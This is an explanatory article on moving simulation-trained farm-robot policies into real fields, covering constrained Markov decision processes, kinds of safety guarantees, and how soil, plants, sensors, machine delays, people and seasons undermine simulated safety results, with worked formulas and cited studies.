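# Moving Simulation-Trained Policies to Farm Robots Without Losing Their Safety Guarantees

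## What is a simulation-trained farm robot, and what counts as a safety guarantee?

A simulation-trained farm robot follows a rule learned in a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. Developers copy the rule onto a real robot, often with no further training, and send it to work among crops. A safety guarantee for such a robot is a statement that a named harm will not happen, or will happen only rarely, as long as certain assumptions about the world hold. Much of the difficulty lies in these assumptions, because developers usually check them in the model but farmers rely on them in the field.

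### The machines and what they can harm

*Food's future* (Nleya, Ndlovu and Velempini, 2026), a review of agricultural robotics, describes farm robots ranging from small machines with a single job, such as weeding, to large platforms that prepare soil, plant and spray. The heavier robots include self-driving tractors. Much lighter wheeled robots drive between crop rows, often under leaves that block satellite positioning. Robot arms prune or pick, usually from a mobile base.

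A tractor can kill whether or not anyone is driving it. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, provisionally counted 29 deaths in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2025/26. Seven of the dead were members of the public, including three children. Moving or overturning vehicles caused eight of the deaths. These figures cover farm work in general, not robots, but they show how dangerous heavy farm vehicles can be. The tool behind the tractor is dangerous too, and a guarantee about the tractor's path would not cover injuries from it. WorkSafe Queensland's *Workplace incident* describes a farm worker who suffered serious leg injuries in January 2026 in the moving parts of a tractor-mounted vegetable harvester.

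Lighter robots have less momentum, but some are dangerous in other ways. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that drives along strawberry rows at night and shines ultraviolet light on the plants to control mildew. The light harms human eyes, and the robot may meet field workers, untrained visitors, children and animals. Robot arms are more likely to damage the crop or themselves. A picking arm often has to push unripe strawberries aside to reach a ripe one, and Williams and Polydoros (2025), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting*, lowered their arm's score for every unripe berry it displaced. Harm can therefore mean anything from a death to a bruised berry, and a safety figure means little unless we know which harm it counts.

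### How the robot learns

The learned rule, called a policy, is usually a neural network that turns what the robot senses into its next action. In *LeCropFollow*, Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues (2026) built a policy for a small robot that drives under tall corn. A separate network first converts each camera image into a map of where the two crop rows probably are. The policy then uses that map and the previous command to choose a forward speed and a turning rate, 20 times a second.

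In reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains such a policy by letting it act, giving each step a numerical reward, and adjusting the network so that actions that led to high totals become more likely. *End-to-End Crop Row Navigation via LiDAR-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mineiro, Affonso and Becker, 2025) uses a simple reward for a row-following robot with a laser scanner. The robot earns reward for moving forward, earns less when its steering changes abruptly, and receives a deduction for a collision.

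The trial and error takes place in a simulator, a program that computes what happens after each action and what the sensors would register. The simulator can be crude. Tommaselli and colleagues trained their policy among untextured cylinders, 80% of them green, in rows 0.75 m apart. Each practice run ended at a collision, after 120 m, or after 500 decisions. Training took 11.4 hours on one graphics card. The team then put the policy on a real robot in real corn without retraining it, which is known as zero-shot transfer. Over twelve runs of 74.6 m in flowering corn, the robot averaged 5.1 collisions per run, about one every 15 m, and someone put it back in the middle of the row after each one. Two established navigation systems did no better in the same field, averaging 5.3 and 6.5 collisions. The result is a success for navigation research, but it is not evidence that the robot is safe.

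Developers start training in simulation rather than in the field mostly because a new policy acts more or less at random. Bashir, Ghose and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting*, point out that exploratory movements can damage plants, growing equipment and the arm. In a simulator the same mistakes do no damage, and developers can repeat a situation exactly. *Agri-Sim* (2026), a simulation platform for greenhouse robots, gives this repeatability as a main reason for simulating. Crops are also seasonal, so Williams and Polydoros tested their arm on plastic strawberries while they waited for the picking season.

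Speed is the other usual reason for training in simulation, though simulation is not always faster. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern simulators compress hours of robot experience into minutes. But Williams and Polydoros needed 48 hours on a powerful graphics processor for 2 million steps, which would take the real arm about 28 hours at its rate of 20 decisions a second. Their simulator was slow largely because it had to produce detailed images for two cameras. Simulation was still worthwhile because the robot's mistakes there were harmless.

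The price is the sim-to-real gap: soil, plants, light and sensors never behave quite as they do in the program.

### Safety as a limit: the constrained Markov decision process

In both row-following projects a collision simply lowers the reward. Safety is then one ingredient of a score, and nothing in the score states how many collisions are too many. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps the two apart. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The constrained version adds a safety cost, a second number that records harm or rule-breaking, and a limit on it. As and colleagues state the problem in this form:

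$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r<sub>t</sub> and c<sub>t</sub> are the reward and the safety cost at step t, and d is the limit. 𝔼 is the average over all the runs that the policy and chance could produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less and keeps an endless sum finite. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average discounted reward among all policies whose average discounted safety cost is at most d. For a row robot, the reward might be metres driven and the cost collisions.

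Discounting is natural for reward but a little strange for harm, because a later collision hurts the plant or person just as much. With γ = 0.99, the value that both row-following teams used for their rewards, and 20 decisions a second, a collision five seconds into the run counts for 37% as much as one at the start. A collision after a full minute counts for less than 0.001% as much.

The average also depends on the probabilities used to compute it, which come from the simulator during training. A policy can meet the limit in simulation and exceed it in a field where the same action has different results.

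### The three parts of a guarantee

The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) states that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. It helps to split any guarantee into the property (what will or will not happen), the assumptions about the world, and how confident we can be that the property follows from those assumptions.

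Adam and colleagues are unusually open about all of this in their analysis of the ultraviolet robot. Their property concerns a person being within 3 m of the robot while it moves from one row to the next, and they count the injury as having happened at that moment. They assume, among other things, that the person may walk in any direction, that no barrier keeps people out, and that the robot pauses if it detects someone more than 3 m away. They give a high-performance detector a 99% chance of noticing a person, and an ordinary one a 70% chance at 3 to 7 m and a 40% chance beyond that. They also assume that a person who knows the risk takes the last step into the danger zone with probability 0.3, and a determined person with probability 1. A program called a model checker then examines every state the model can reach and calculates the probability of the event, which is the confidence part.

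The calculation is exact, but the team chose the detection figures as scenarios rather than measuring them. That is sensible for comparing designs before building anything. But if fog on the lens cut real detection from 99% to 60%, the calculated risk would no longer describe the robot, even though the mathematics was correct. This is why it is important to state the operating conditions, meaning the soils, slopes, crops, weather, speeds and bystanders for which the robot counts as safe.

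### One robot, four kinds of guarantee

The example here is an imaginary robot that drives between rows of corn at up to 1 m/s, has a camera at the front, and must stop for people. Its safety property is that it never touches a person while it is moving. The robot's speed and surroundings come from Tommaselli and colleagues, and the requirement to stop comes from Adam and colleagues.

Neither of the two row-following policies could do this job, because neither can stop the robot. Tommaselli and colleagues set a minimum forward speed of 0.1 m/s, and Mineiro and colleagues hold the speed constant and let the policy control only the steering. Both designs suit row following, but the imaginary robot needs either a policy that can choose to stop or a separate component that applies the brakes.

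Developers could offer four quite different statements about it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of guarantee | Statement about the row robot | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | It never touches a person while moving, provided the person is in view from a stated distance and walks no faster than a stated speed, and the robot brakes at least as hard as a stated figure | Deduction from the conditions |
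| Probability bound | In at least 99.9% of passes along a row it touches nobody while moving, for a stated mix of fields and people | Calculation or sampling over that mix |
| Limit on average cost | It spends on average at most 0.1 seconds per pass moving within 3 m of a person | Average over many passes, usually simulated |
| Record of passed tests | In 60 trials in two fields in June, with a dummy stepping out of the corn, it stopped before contact every time | Observation |

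A **worst-case proof**, the top level of Brunke and colleagues' scale, shows that the constraint holds at every moment, provided the proof's conditions are met. A child crouching behind leaves is not visible from the stated distance, so the proof does not cover that child. Developers can weaken the conditions until they hold almost everywhere, but the robot will then probably have to move very slowly. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts robot safety claims by their evidence, calls the remaining gap between proof and world an inevitable "abstraction gap".

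**Probability bound.** A bound on the probability of failure can apply to each time step or to a whole run. Brunke and colleagues write it for each time step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) writes it for the whole run, requiring the robot to stay safe from the first step to the last with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. If a robot makes 20 decisions a second, each safe with probability 99.9%, and failures are independent, it has only about a 30% chance of getting through one minute without a failure, so a farmer would care about the bound per run.

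A CMDP provides a **limit on average cost**, which is easy to misread as a probability bound. Suppose the imaginary robot makes 99 passes without coming near anyone, then on the hundredth drives for ten seconds within 3 m of a person. Its average is 0.1 seconds per pass, exactly the limit, but at 1 m/s ten seconds is long enough to run that person over.

Mestres and colleagues show when a limit on average cost also limits the probability of an unsafe run. Let the cost be 1 for every unsafe step and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Any run with an unsafe step then costs at least 1, so if the average total cost per run is at most δ, the share of runs containing an unsafe step is also at most δ. A small share of unsafe runs doesn't ensure a low average cost, since one rare bad run can contain many unsafe steps. Discounting weakens the guarantee. By their formula, with γ = 0.99 and runs of 500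 steps, a constraint meant to keep 99% of runs safe guarantees only about 70%. They still used discounting in their experiments because the policies performed better with it.

**Record of passed tests.** Only this kind of guarantee is based directly on performance in the real field, provided the tests took place there. Mineiro and colleagues' policy completed 15 out of 15 simulated straight rows of 100 m. It averaged 84 m before a collision or the end of the row in rows curved like those it had trained on, and 9 m in the most tightly curved rows. *FlowRow* (2026) reports on an orchard robot whose policy learned from demonstrations recorded in simulation. On its first outings in real orchards, it completed without human intervention all three runs within a row and three of five runs that involved changing rows. In a further, deliberately harder run, its depth camera did not reliably detect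 a thin signpost, and a person had to step in.

A few test runs without a failure are weak evidence of safety. At the usual 95% confidence level, three clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%, and fifteen clean runs with a rate as high as 18%. Both figures assume that the runs are independent and that future work resembles the tests, and the second assumption is generous on a farm. Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes the same complaint in *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* about manufacturers who cite hours of operation without an injury. Shutske calls the hours a start, but also wants to know what the machine encountered during them, how its safety functions performed and how many close calls there were.

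The definition of a pass can also make a robot look safer than it is. In simulation, Bashir and colleagues' lettuce-harvesting arm reached 198 of 200 targets, but it kept to a safe path on only 185 of the attempts. If reaching the target counts as a pass, the arm scores nearly perfectly, even though it left the path that protects the crop about one time in thirteen.

Proof is not always the strongest of these four kinds of guarantee. A proof whose conditions fail every wet morning may be worth less than a long, honest test record from wet mornings. In practice a single machine will need several kinds at once, and the combination is not as strong as its strongest part. The imaginary robot might have a proof that it always brakes in time once it has detected a person. If the only evidence about detection is a few dozen trials with a dummy, the evidence that the robot will stop for a person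 in the corn is no stronger than those trials.

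## How does a real field differ from a simulated one?

A simulator contains only what its developers put into it, which for a farm robot usually means firm ground, rigid plants, sensor readings that depend only on the geometry of the scene, and a machine that carries out every command. Any of these assumptions can fail in a real field, and a single rain shower can make several fail at once.

Most of the omissions are deliberate, because simulating mud or leaves in detail is too slow for millions of training steps. They become a safety problem when they hide something that could hurt a person, the crop or the robot.

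### The simulators farm researchers use

Researchers usually build a farm inside a general-purpose robot simulator. Tommaselli and colleagues put their coloured cylinders in Gazebo, an open-source simulator, and *agriFrame* (2025) describes a Gazebo greenhouse with tomatoes that a robot arm can pick. Mineiro and colleagues chose Nvidia's Isaac Sim, which computes physics on a graphics processor. It came with no plantations, so they had to model their own. For winter pruning, Jain, Grimm and Lee built apple and cherry orchards in PyBullet, a free physics library (*Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The *Agri-Sim* greenhouse runs in Unity, a video game engine.

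*AgriGen* (Bajpai, Tleiji and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that automatically generates row crops, orchards and vineyards in Isaac Sim. It loads only the ground near the robot, so a landscape 50 km on a side runs as fast as a 50 m plot, at about 60 frames per second on the fastest computer tested. The size of a simulated farm is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, but its physics still is. A mathematical noise function generates the hills, and the ground is a fixed mesh of triangles with adjustable friction. Small irregularities in the soil come from bump mapping, a graphics technique that changes how a surface reflects light without changing its shape, so they appear in the robot's camera images but don't affect its wheels.

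### Ground

Wheel slip is the share of a wheel's turning that doesn't carry the robot forward. *A Physics-Based Continuum Model for Versatile, Scalable, and Fast Terramechanics Simulation* (2025), which compares simulated rover wheels with NASA slope tests, defines it as:

$$s = 1 - \frac{v}{\omega r}$$

Here v is the travel speed, ω is how fast the wheel turns and r is its radius, so ωr is the speed of the wheel's rim. If the rim moves at 1.0 m/s and slip is 20%, the robot travels at 0.8 m/s. A robot that measures distance by counting wheel turns will record 100 m when it has covered only 80 m. If it uses that count to find the end of a 100 m row, it will turn 20 m too early, into the crop.

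A tractor's wheels can slip by 20% without a malfunction. In *A simulation model to predict agricultural tractor-semi-trailer combination traction performance*, the tractor pulls most efficiently at about that level. Slip also changes with the job. *Estimation of wheel slip in 2WD mode for an agricultural tractor* cites a ploughing trial in which slip rose by about 116% when speed increased from 0.54 to 1.53 m/s.

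Unequal slip on the two sides steers a vehicle off its path. *Perception and Localization Error Propagation and Robust Path-Tracking Control for Agricultural Machinery* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of navigation in hilly orchards, describes a trial on a tracked vehicle. Estimating the slip of each track and correcting for it cut the largest deviation from the path by 78% at 0.35 m/s and by 63% at 0.75 m/s. Sideways sliding is harder to correct because no simple sensor measures it. The controller in *A Predictive Control Strategy to Offset-Point Tracking for Agricultural Mobile Robots* (2026) has to estimate it from how far the robot strays from its expected position.

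Many robot simulators reduce grip to a friction coefficient. The wheel holds until the force passes a limit, and then it skids. Soil gives way more gradually, because the wheel also sinks and pushes earth aside. The usual starting point for modelling this is Bekker's pressure-sinkage formula:

$$p = \left(\frac{k_c}{b} + k_\phi\right) d^{\,n}$$

The pressure under the wheel is p, the depth the wheel sinks is d, and the width of the contact area is b. The two k values describe the parts of the soil's stiffness that come from its stickiness and from friction between its grains. The exponent n sets how quickly resistance grows with depth.

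In *Tracking the Ground*, Montagnon, Laconte and colleagues (2026) drove a 700 kg farm robot on four wheels, each 0.14 m wide. Each wheel carries about 1,720 N. Assuming a contact patch 0.20 m long, the pressure is about 61 kPa. *Hybrid Terrain-Aware Path Planning* (2025) lists stiffness values for loam of k<sub>c</sub> = 1,000 and k<sub>φ</sub> = 1.8 million, with an exponent of n = 1. With these values, the wheel would sink 61,000 ÷ (1,000/0.14 + 1,800,000) ≈ 0.034 m, or 3.4 cm. If rain halved both stiffness values, the wheel would sink 6.8 cm.

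The arithmetic is easy, but finding the right soil values is hard. The loam figures are generic values from a lookup table, and Montagnon and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true values during normal field work without running separate tests.

Sinkage is only half of the problem. The soil's shear strength determines how hard a wheel can push or brake before the ground under it tears. The standard formula is:

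$$\tau = c + \sigma \tan\varphi$$

Here τ is the soil's shear strength, c is the cohesion that holds it together without any load, σ is the pressure on the soil, and φ is its friction angle. *Determining the Shear Strength and Permeability of Soils* reports that the cohesion of one paddy-field soil was 53.0 kPa at 10% water content and 19.7 kPa at 22%. Under the same 61 kPa wheel, and assuming a friction angle of 25° for illustration, shear strength drops by about 40%, from about 82 to 48 kPa.

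Drier soil is not always stronger, though. Two other samples from the same region were most cohesive at 13% and 16% water, and less cohesive when wetter or drier. Roots also affect cohesion. In *Composite root-soil mechanics of native vegetation in Central-Western Inner Mongolia*, bare soil at 3.5% moisture had a cohesion of 2.46 kPa, and the same soil with sea buckthorn roots had 8.60 kPa. Moisture can change considerably within hours, according to *Application of the TDR Soil Moisture Sensor for Terramechanical Research*, so a friction value measured in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

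Better soil physics has limited benefit. *RoverDevKit* (2026) compares a Bekker-type model with measurements on single lunar-rover wheels. The median error in pulling force was 27%, and the model underestimated sinkage by a median of 52%. On another set of wheel tests, it overestimated sinkage by a median of 385%. These wheels were small and rigid, whereas a farm tyre flexes. *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension* (2026) reports that its model used a rigid wheel while the rover had flexible ones, and the policies still worked on loose sand. A policy can still work when the soil model is poor, but crossing sand is a much weaker test than predicting where a machine will stop.

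Montagnon and colleagues measured how deep a robot's wheels sank as it drove by comparing laser scans of the ground ahead of the wheels and behind them. On a seedbed that the team had watered with the equivalent of up to 20 mm of rain, sinkage rose and fell with the amount of water. In one place the left and right wheels sank to different depths, which never happens in a simulator with uniform soil. The fitted model predicted the ground 0.8 m ahead almost to within sensor noise. Estimating a separate depth for each side did not improve the prediction, probably because the soil changed faster than the estimate could follow.

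A wrong friction value does the most harm when a machine brakes downhill. Zhang and colleagues give 5–15° as typical slopes in hilly orchards. Suppose a machine brakes from 10 km/h on a 15° descent. With an illustrative friction coefficient of 0.6, it stops in about 1.2 m. With an equally illustrative 0.2, it never stops, because a coefficient below tan 15° (about 0.27) is too low to hold it on the slope. A simulator with level ground and good grip would give a stopping distance of 0.7 m and would not show that the machine could fail to stop.

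### Plants

Tommaselli and colleagues used the simplest simulated crop, plain cylinders, and set them in long, unbroken rows. In their real cornfield, the left row was largely missing for 8.7 m. They cite earlier work in which gaps and similar irregularities caused about half of an under-canopy robot's failures.

More elaborate simulators use detailed plant models. Bajpai and colleagues supply ten versions each of apple trees, lemon trees, cabbages, sugar beets and grapevines. Varying the layout and spacing makes a simulated field look diverse, but a real orchard of thousands of apple trees contains some far more unusual than any of the ten models. *Field2Sim* (2025) instead builds plant models from photographs taken in the field.

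Developers can also grow plants from rules. Jain and colleagues used L-Py, a program in which a grammar specifies how a trunk produces branches and how branches produce shoots. They added a yearly cycle of pruning and of tying branches to wires, because orchard trees get their shape from both. To bend a branch to its wire, they used the formula for a beam fixed at one end:

$$y(x) = \frac{\delta}{2L^3}\,x^2(3L - x)$$

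L is the length of the branch, δ is how far its tip must move to reach the wire, and y is how far the branch moves at distance x from its base. The branch's midpoint moves 31% as far as its tip. The wood's stiffness cancels out of the formula, so the team didn't have to measure any real branches. For the same reason, the formula gives the shape of a tied branch but not how hard the branch pushes back or when it snaps.

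The team compared the simulated trees with scans of real ones and consulted a horticultural expert, but did not formally test whether the geometry matched real orchards statistically. On the first visit to an experimental cherry orchard, the team found that the trees leaned at about 45°, more steeply than assumed in training, and that 13 of the 14 chosen cutting points lay outside the space in which the policy had been trained.

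A robot that moves plants aside needs a simulator in which plants bend. In *Find the Fruit*, Subedi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to push stems and leaves away until a hidden fruit came into view. They modelled the plant with the finite element method, which divides an object into small connected pieces and computes how each one deforms. The policy succeeded in 96.1% of 20,000 simulated attempts. On five physical plants, with 45 attempts each, it succeeded in 84%, 87%, 87%, 71% and 29%, or about 72% overall. The physical test was, if anything, more lenient, since the fruit had to stay visible for only five frames, compared with more than ten steps in simulation.

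The 29% came from a bushy plant with no clear central stem. The policy handled its shape poorly, but the main cause was its stiffness, because moving the plant took more torque than the motors could supply. All five plants were artificial, so the trials could not show what happens to living tissue.

Living plants are also harder to sense. *STEMbot* (2026) describes a robot that moves along branches and builds three-dimensional maps of plants. The robot's maps had larger errors for live plants than for artificial ones. The live plants flexed, and the software more often confused one plant part with another. A single leaf could also cover the robot's distance sensor.

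Simulators usually leave out breakage altogether. The *Agri-Sim* greenhouse, for example, does not model flexible branches and leaves, or the mechanics of fruit coming off the plant. If nothing in the simulator can break, training never penalises a policy for pulling too hard, and the policy may tear a whole truss off a real tomato plant. The missing forces can be measured. Vasios (2024), in *Bridging the Simulation to Reality Gap in Robotics*, bent, pulled and twisted real mushrooms to set the parameters of a harvesting simulator, and put a force sensor on an expert picker. That is a lot of work for one crop, and another variety or stage of ripeness would probably need new measurements.

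### Sensors

A simulated depth camera can return an exact distance for every pixel. A real one usually projects infrared light, and sunlight can interfere because it also contains a lot of infrared. Zhang and colleagues cite field measurements in which one popular depth camera worked only between 0.16 and 1.40 m and returned a distance for about 90% of its pixels, while an older model did so for fewer than 25%. With a range of 1.4 m, a robot moving at 1 m/s has at most 1.4 seconds to detect a person and stop.

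A missing reading can be more dangerous than an inaccurate one. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light worked well when it pointed up into the canopy. When it faced along the orchard, it returned no depth for some posts and trunks that were well within its range. If the software treats "no reading" as "nothing there", the robot drives into the post. A simulator that always returns a distance will never expose this mistake.

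Some teams change the surroundings to suit the sensor. The harvester in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) extends a screen to keep direct sun off the trees. Its own arms still block the camera's view as they work.

Ordinary colour cameras have trouble with sunlight too. In *Sensing-based Robustness Challenges in Agricultural Robotic Harvesting*, Beldek, Sariyildiz and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used detection network on apples and oranges laid out under a camera. It found 100% of the fruit indoors, 89% in shade and 69% in direct sun. In direct sun, it found only 35% of the oranges on a plain background but 88% when the team added distracting background material. A developer who only made the simulator's pictures brighter and more cluttered would not have predicted that. The fruit lay on a metal grid, not on trees, so the exact percentages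 apply only to this set-up.

Dust, rain and dirt are harder to quantify. TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, an opinion piece by a manager at the tractor maker John Deere, names dust and rain among the conditions an autonomous farm machine must handle but gives no measurements. A splash of mud on a lens covers the same part of every frame until someone wipes it off, hiding anyone who walks in that part of the view. Software can't average it out as it can the random noise that developers often add to simulated images, because that noise changes from frame to frame.

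Satellite positioning gets worse under leaves and between hills. Zhang and colleagues cite tests of a moving receiver whose typical error was 0.15 m in an open field, 0.18 m in an orchard and 1.13 m in mountainous farmland. With corn rows 0.75 m apart, an error of 1.13 m could put a robot in the wrong row. Tomaštík and Everett (2023), in *Static Positioning under Tree Canopy Using Low-Cost GNSS Receivers*, obtained median errors below 10 cm even under trees, but their receiver stood still for 20 minutes and they computed the positions afterwards. A moving robot can't do either. Its position estimate can also jump when the receiver loses its precise fix, which can produce a sharp steering command. Simulated satellite noise needs to include such jumps, because small random errors around the true position won't reproduce them.

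### The machine itself

In a simple simulator, a command takes effect at the next time step. Large farm machines often steer, brake and lift with hydraulics, which move only after a valve opens and oil pressure builds. Cold oil flows more slowly, so the delay varies with the weather. At 10 km/h, each extra 0.3 seconds of delay before braking adds 0.8 m to the stopping distance.

Even small electric robots respond gradually, sometimes by design. Tommaselli and colleagues smooth commands by mixing 30% of each new one with 70% of the previous output. After a sudden change, the output takes seven steps, about a third of a second, to cover more than 90% of the difference. Developers can reproduce a known delay like this exactly in simulation. If the delay is unknown, they can train a model of the motors or hydraulics on recordings, but the recordings only reflect the machine's condition on the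 day they were made.

Field work also slows a machine. In *Analysis of the Effect of Tillage Depth on the Working Performance*, a tractor ploughed at depths from 12 to 20 cm. Compared with ordinary driving, the load slowed its engine, and its front wheels turned up to 4% more slowly in sandy loam, 10% in loam and 22% in clay loam. Wheel slip reduces speed further. If the wheels turn 22% too slowly and slip by 20%, a tractor that should travel at 1.0 m/s travels at about 0.62 m/s.

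A farm robot's weight changes as it empties a spray tank or fills with harvested crop. A full 300-litre water tank would add 300 kg to the 700 kg robot in the earlier example. By Bekker's formula, its wheels would then sink 4.8 cm instead of 3.4 cm, assuming the same contact area. A full tank may also raise the centre of gravity, and a half-full one sloshes in turns, so the robot could tip on a slope that it crossed safely when empty. *Stability Prediction for UGV Based on Drone-Borne LiDAR Terrain Mapping* describes one way to measure how load affects traction. The researchers tethered an unmanned vehicle to a force gauge and tested it with different payloads, on soils of different density and on vegetation.

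A farm robot's tread gradually wears down, its joints loosen and its brakes weaken, while a simulator built from design drawings continues to model a new machine.

### People and animals

The 65 models that Bajpai and colleagues released with their framework are all vegetation, and the cylinder rows of Tommaselli and colleagues contained no people either. Neither team set out to study human safety, but a policy trained in such a world has never encountered a person.

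Developers can add walking figures to a simulation, but these follow a fixed script, and farm workers don't. Workers crouch to pick, which changes their outline. They also lie under trailers to clear blockages and back out of rows while talking to someone. Children may treat the robot as a toy or hide from it. People also change their behaviour as they get used to a machine, which a fixed script cannot show. After the robot has stopped for them many times, some will probably no longer look out for it.

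According to the TechRadar piece, a machine also has to tell an animal in its path from an object blowing across the field. If it stops for every plastic bag, farmers will switch the function off, and if it ignores too much, it will run over a fawn lying still in the grass. A simulated field without bags or fawns doesn't help developers choose between these errors.

### Time

Even an accurate simulation goes out of date as crops grow. The *Agri-Sim* control panel has settings for date, weather and season, but they change the light and general appearance, not the greenhouse geometry, so the plants do not grow. In a real field, growth changes what a robot can see, how much room it has and how accurately it can locate itself. Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which a low-cost satellite receiver had an average position error of 17–18 cm under trees in leaf and about 7 cm under bare trees.

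A policy can also be designed for a particular season. Jain and colleagues trained their pruning policy for dormant trees, which is appropriate because pruning is done in winter. In summer, leaves would hide many of the branches the robot has to avoid. Corn changes even faster, from seedlings to a closed canopy to cut stalks within a few months, and a row of cylinders represents none of these stages.

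Robots also alter the field. Montagnon and colleagues photographed a rut that their robot had made after only two passes over freshly watered soil, and they cite earlier research in which damage from a light robot lasted through several seasons. A real robot that follows the same line every week drives in a deepening rut, which a simulator with fixed ground does not reproduce.

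## Why can a policy that was safe in simulation be unsafe in the field?

A safety result from a simulator can be correct and still not protect people in the field, because it depends on conditions that rain, mud or tall grass can violate. Braking is the simplest example because one formula is enough to show the whole argument.

### A correct proof on wet ground

Take an imaginary robot tractor that drives at 3 m/s on level ground and must stop for people. Its stopping distance is:

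$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between a person coming into view and the brakes taking hold, μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and ground, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance the robot covers during the delay, and the second is its braking distance. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a μ of 0.4, the robot needs 1.50 + 1.15 = 2.65 m to stop. Its developers can therefore prove that it always stops in time for a person standing 3 m ahead, as long as μ is at least 0.4.

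After rain, the friction coefficient μ falls to 0.2. The braking distance doubles, the total stopping distance rises to 3.79 m, and the robot hits the person at about 1.8 m/s. The proof contains no error, but it doesn't cover wet ground.

On dry ground the robot has 35 cm to spare, which it covers in 0.12 seconds, so it would also break the rule if its brakes responded any later than that, as they might on a cold morning. Slowing to 2.5 m/s would keep it within the rule even on wet ground, with a stopping distance of 2.84 m. But the robot can slow down for wet ground only if it measures the grip on board before it has to brake.

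Like a safety proof, a learned policy can depend on conditions that don't hold in the field, but nobody has written the policy's conditions down. For example, if the simulated tyres always have a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.4 or more, the policy can learn to brake 2.7 m before an obstacle, which may be too short a distance on slipperier ground. With a proof, a farmer can at least read the conditions and keep the machine out of the field when they don't hold.

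### How much worse can the field be?

The stopping rule depends on a few numbers that developers can vary one at a time. But a learned policy makes thousands of decisions in a run, and the simulator is slightly wrong about the result of each. These errors can accumulate, but As and colleagues prove a limit on how much they can add to the safety cost.

Suppose the same policy runs in the simulator and in the field. After each action, the simulator puts the robot in a slightly different state from the one it would really reach. The Wasserstein distance, W, measures this mismatch. It is roughly the average distance by which one would have to shift the simulated next states to make them match the real ones. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that the expected future safety cost can change when the state shifts by one unit. The error in one step can therefore change the cost by at most L ×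 W. The errors from all the steps add up, with later ones counting for less because of the discount factor γ, and the discounts sum to γ/(1 − γ). The result is:

$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\,W$$

C<sub>sim</sub> is the average cost in simulation, and W is an average over the situations the policy encounters there. With γ = 0.99, the sum of the discounts is 99. If L is 0.1 and W is 0.01, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by up to 99 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.099. If the safety limit is 0.1, the bound then guarantees safety only for a policy whose simulated cost is at most 0.001. With γ = 0.999, which gives more weight to later costs, this possible excess grows to about 1.0.

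This is an upper bound, so the real cost may be much lower, even lower than in simulation. But the bound is hard to use on a farm, because nobody can calculate W without data from the real field, and because L is small only if small changes of position make little difference to future harm. That is often false near a plant or a post. A wheel that passes 1 cm from a stem does no harm, but moving it 2 cm toward the stem would crush the plant. With an L of 10 instead of 0.1, the same mismatch could add 9.9 to the cost.

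Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a bound that does not need this smoothness and also counts differences in where runs start:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

c<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible cost in one step. ε<sub>0</sub> and ε<sub>T</sub> are the shares of probability that the simulator assigns wrongly, for the starting state and for the next state after an action. With c<sub>max</sub> = 1, γ = 0.99 and both shares at 1%, the gap can be as large as 100. The bound then rules out nothing, because 100 is also the highest discounted cost any policy could reach. Without smoothness, one wrong step can make every later step costly, and with a 1% chance of a wrong step each time, one eventually happens.

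The starting state should have its own term because a poor starting position can lead to a collision. When Tommaselli and colleagues reviewed their corn robot's collisions, they needed a separate category for runs that went wrong within the first 5 m for this reason.

Even a tiny mismatch between simulation and reality can cause a policy to exceed a safety limit. An example from As and colleagues has two possible actions. In round numbers, the more rewarding action leads to a harmful state 51% of the time in every simulator, which is exactly the safety limit, but 52% of the time in reality. Training always selects this action because it yields more reward and appears to meet the limit, so the policy is unsafe in reality. The other action would have been safe. Averaging over many simulators doesn't help here because they all underestimate the risk.

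The excess in that example is trivial, but whenever taking more risk earns more reward, training pushes the policy right up to the limit and leaves no margin for the simulator's errors. The same team used domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training, to train policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. The policies met their safety limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin on the real machines, and the car often overshot its target.

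### Averages that hide a bad field

Suppose developers test the robot tractor in 100 simulated fields, with a person stepping out 3 m ahead in every run. The tractor always stops in time in 99 fields, but in the last, which is wet clay, it hits the person every time. Its average collision rate is 1%, so it meets a 1% limit on that average, and the farmer who owns the clay field gets a tractor that never stops in time.

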